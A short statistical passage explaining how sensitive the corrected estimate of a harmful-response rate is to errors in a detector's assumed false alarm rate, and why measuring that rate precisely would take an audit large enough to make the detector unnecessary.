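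Estimating the overall rate is much more sensitive to small errors in the assumed false alarm rate. With the right error rates, the correction gives (0.1004 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.10%. If the developer believes that the false alarm rate is 9.9% instead of 10%, the estimate rises to about 0.35%. If they believe it is 10.1%, the estimate is about −0.15%, which is impossible.

Measuring the false alarm rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 90,000 audited harmless responses. A random audit of that size would find about 90 harmful ones. Counting them would give the rate of harm with a standard error of about a tenth of its value, so the developer would not need the detector.
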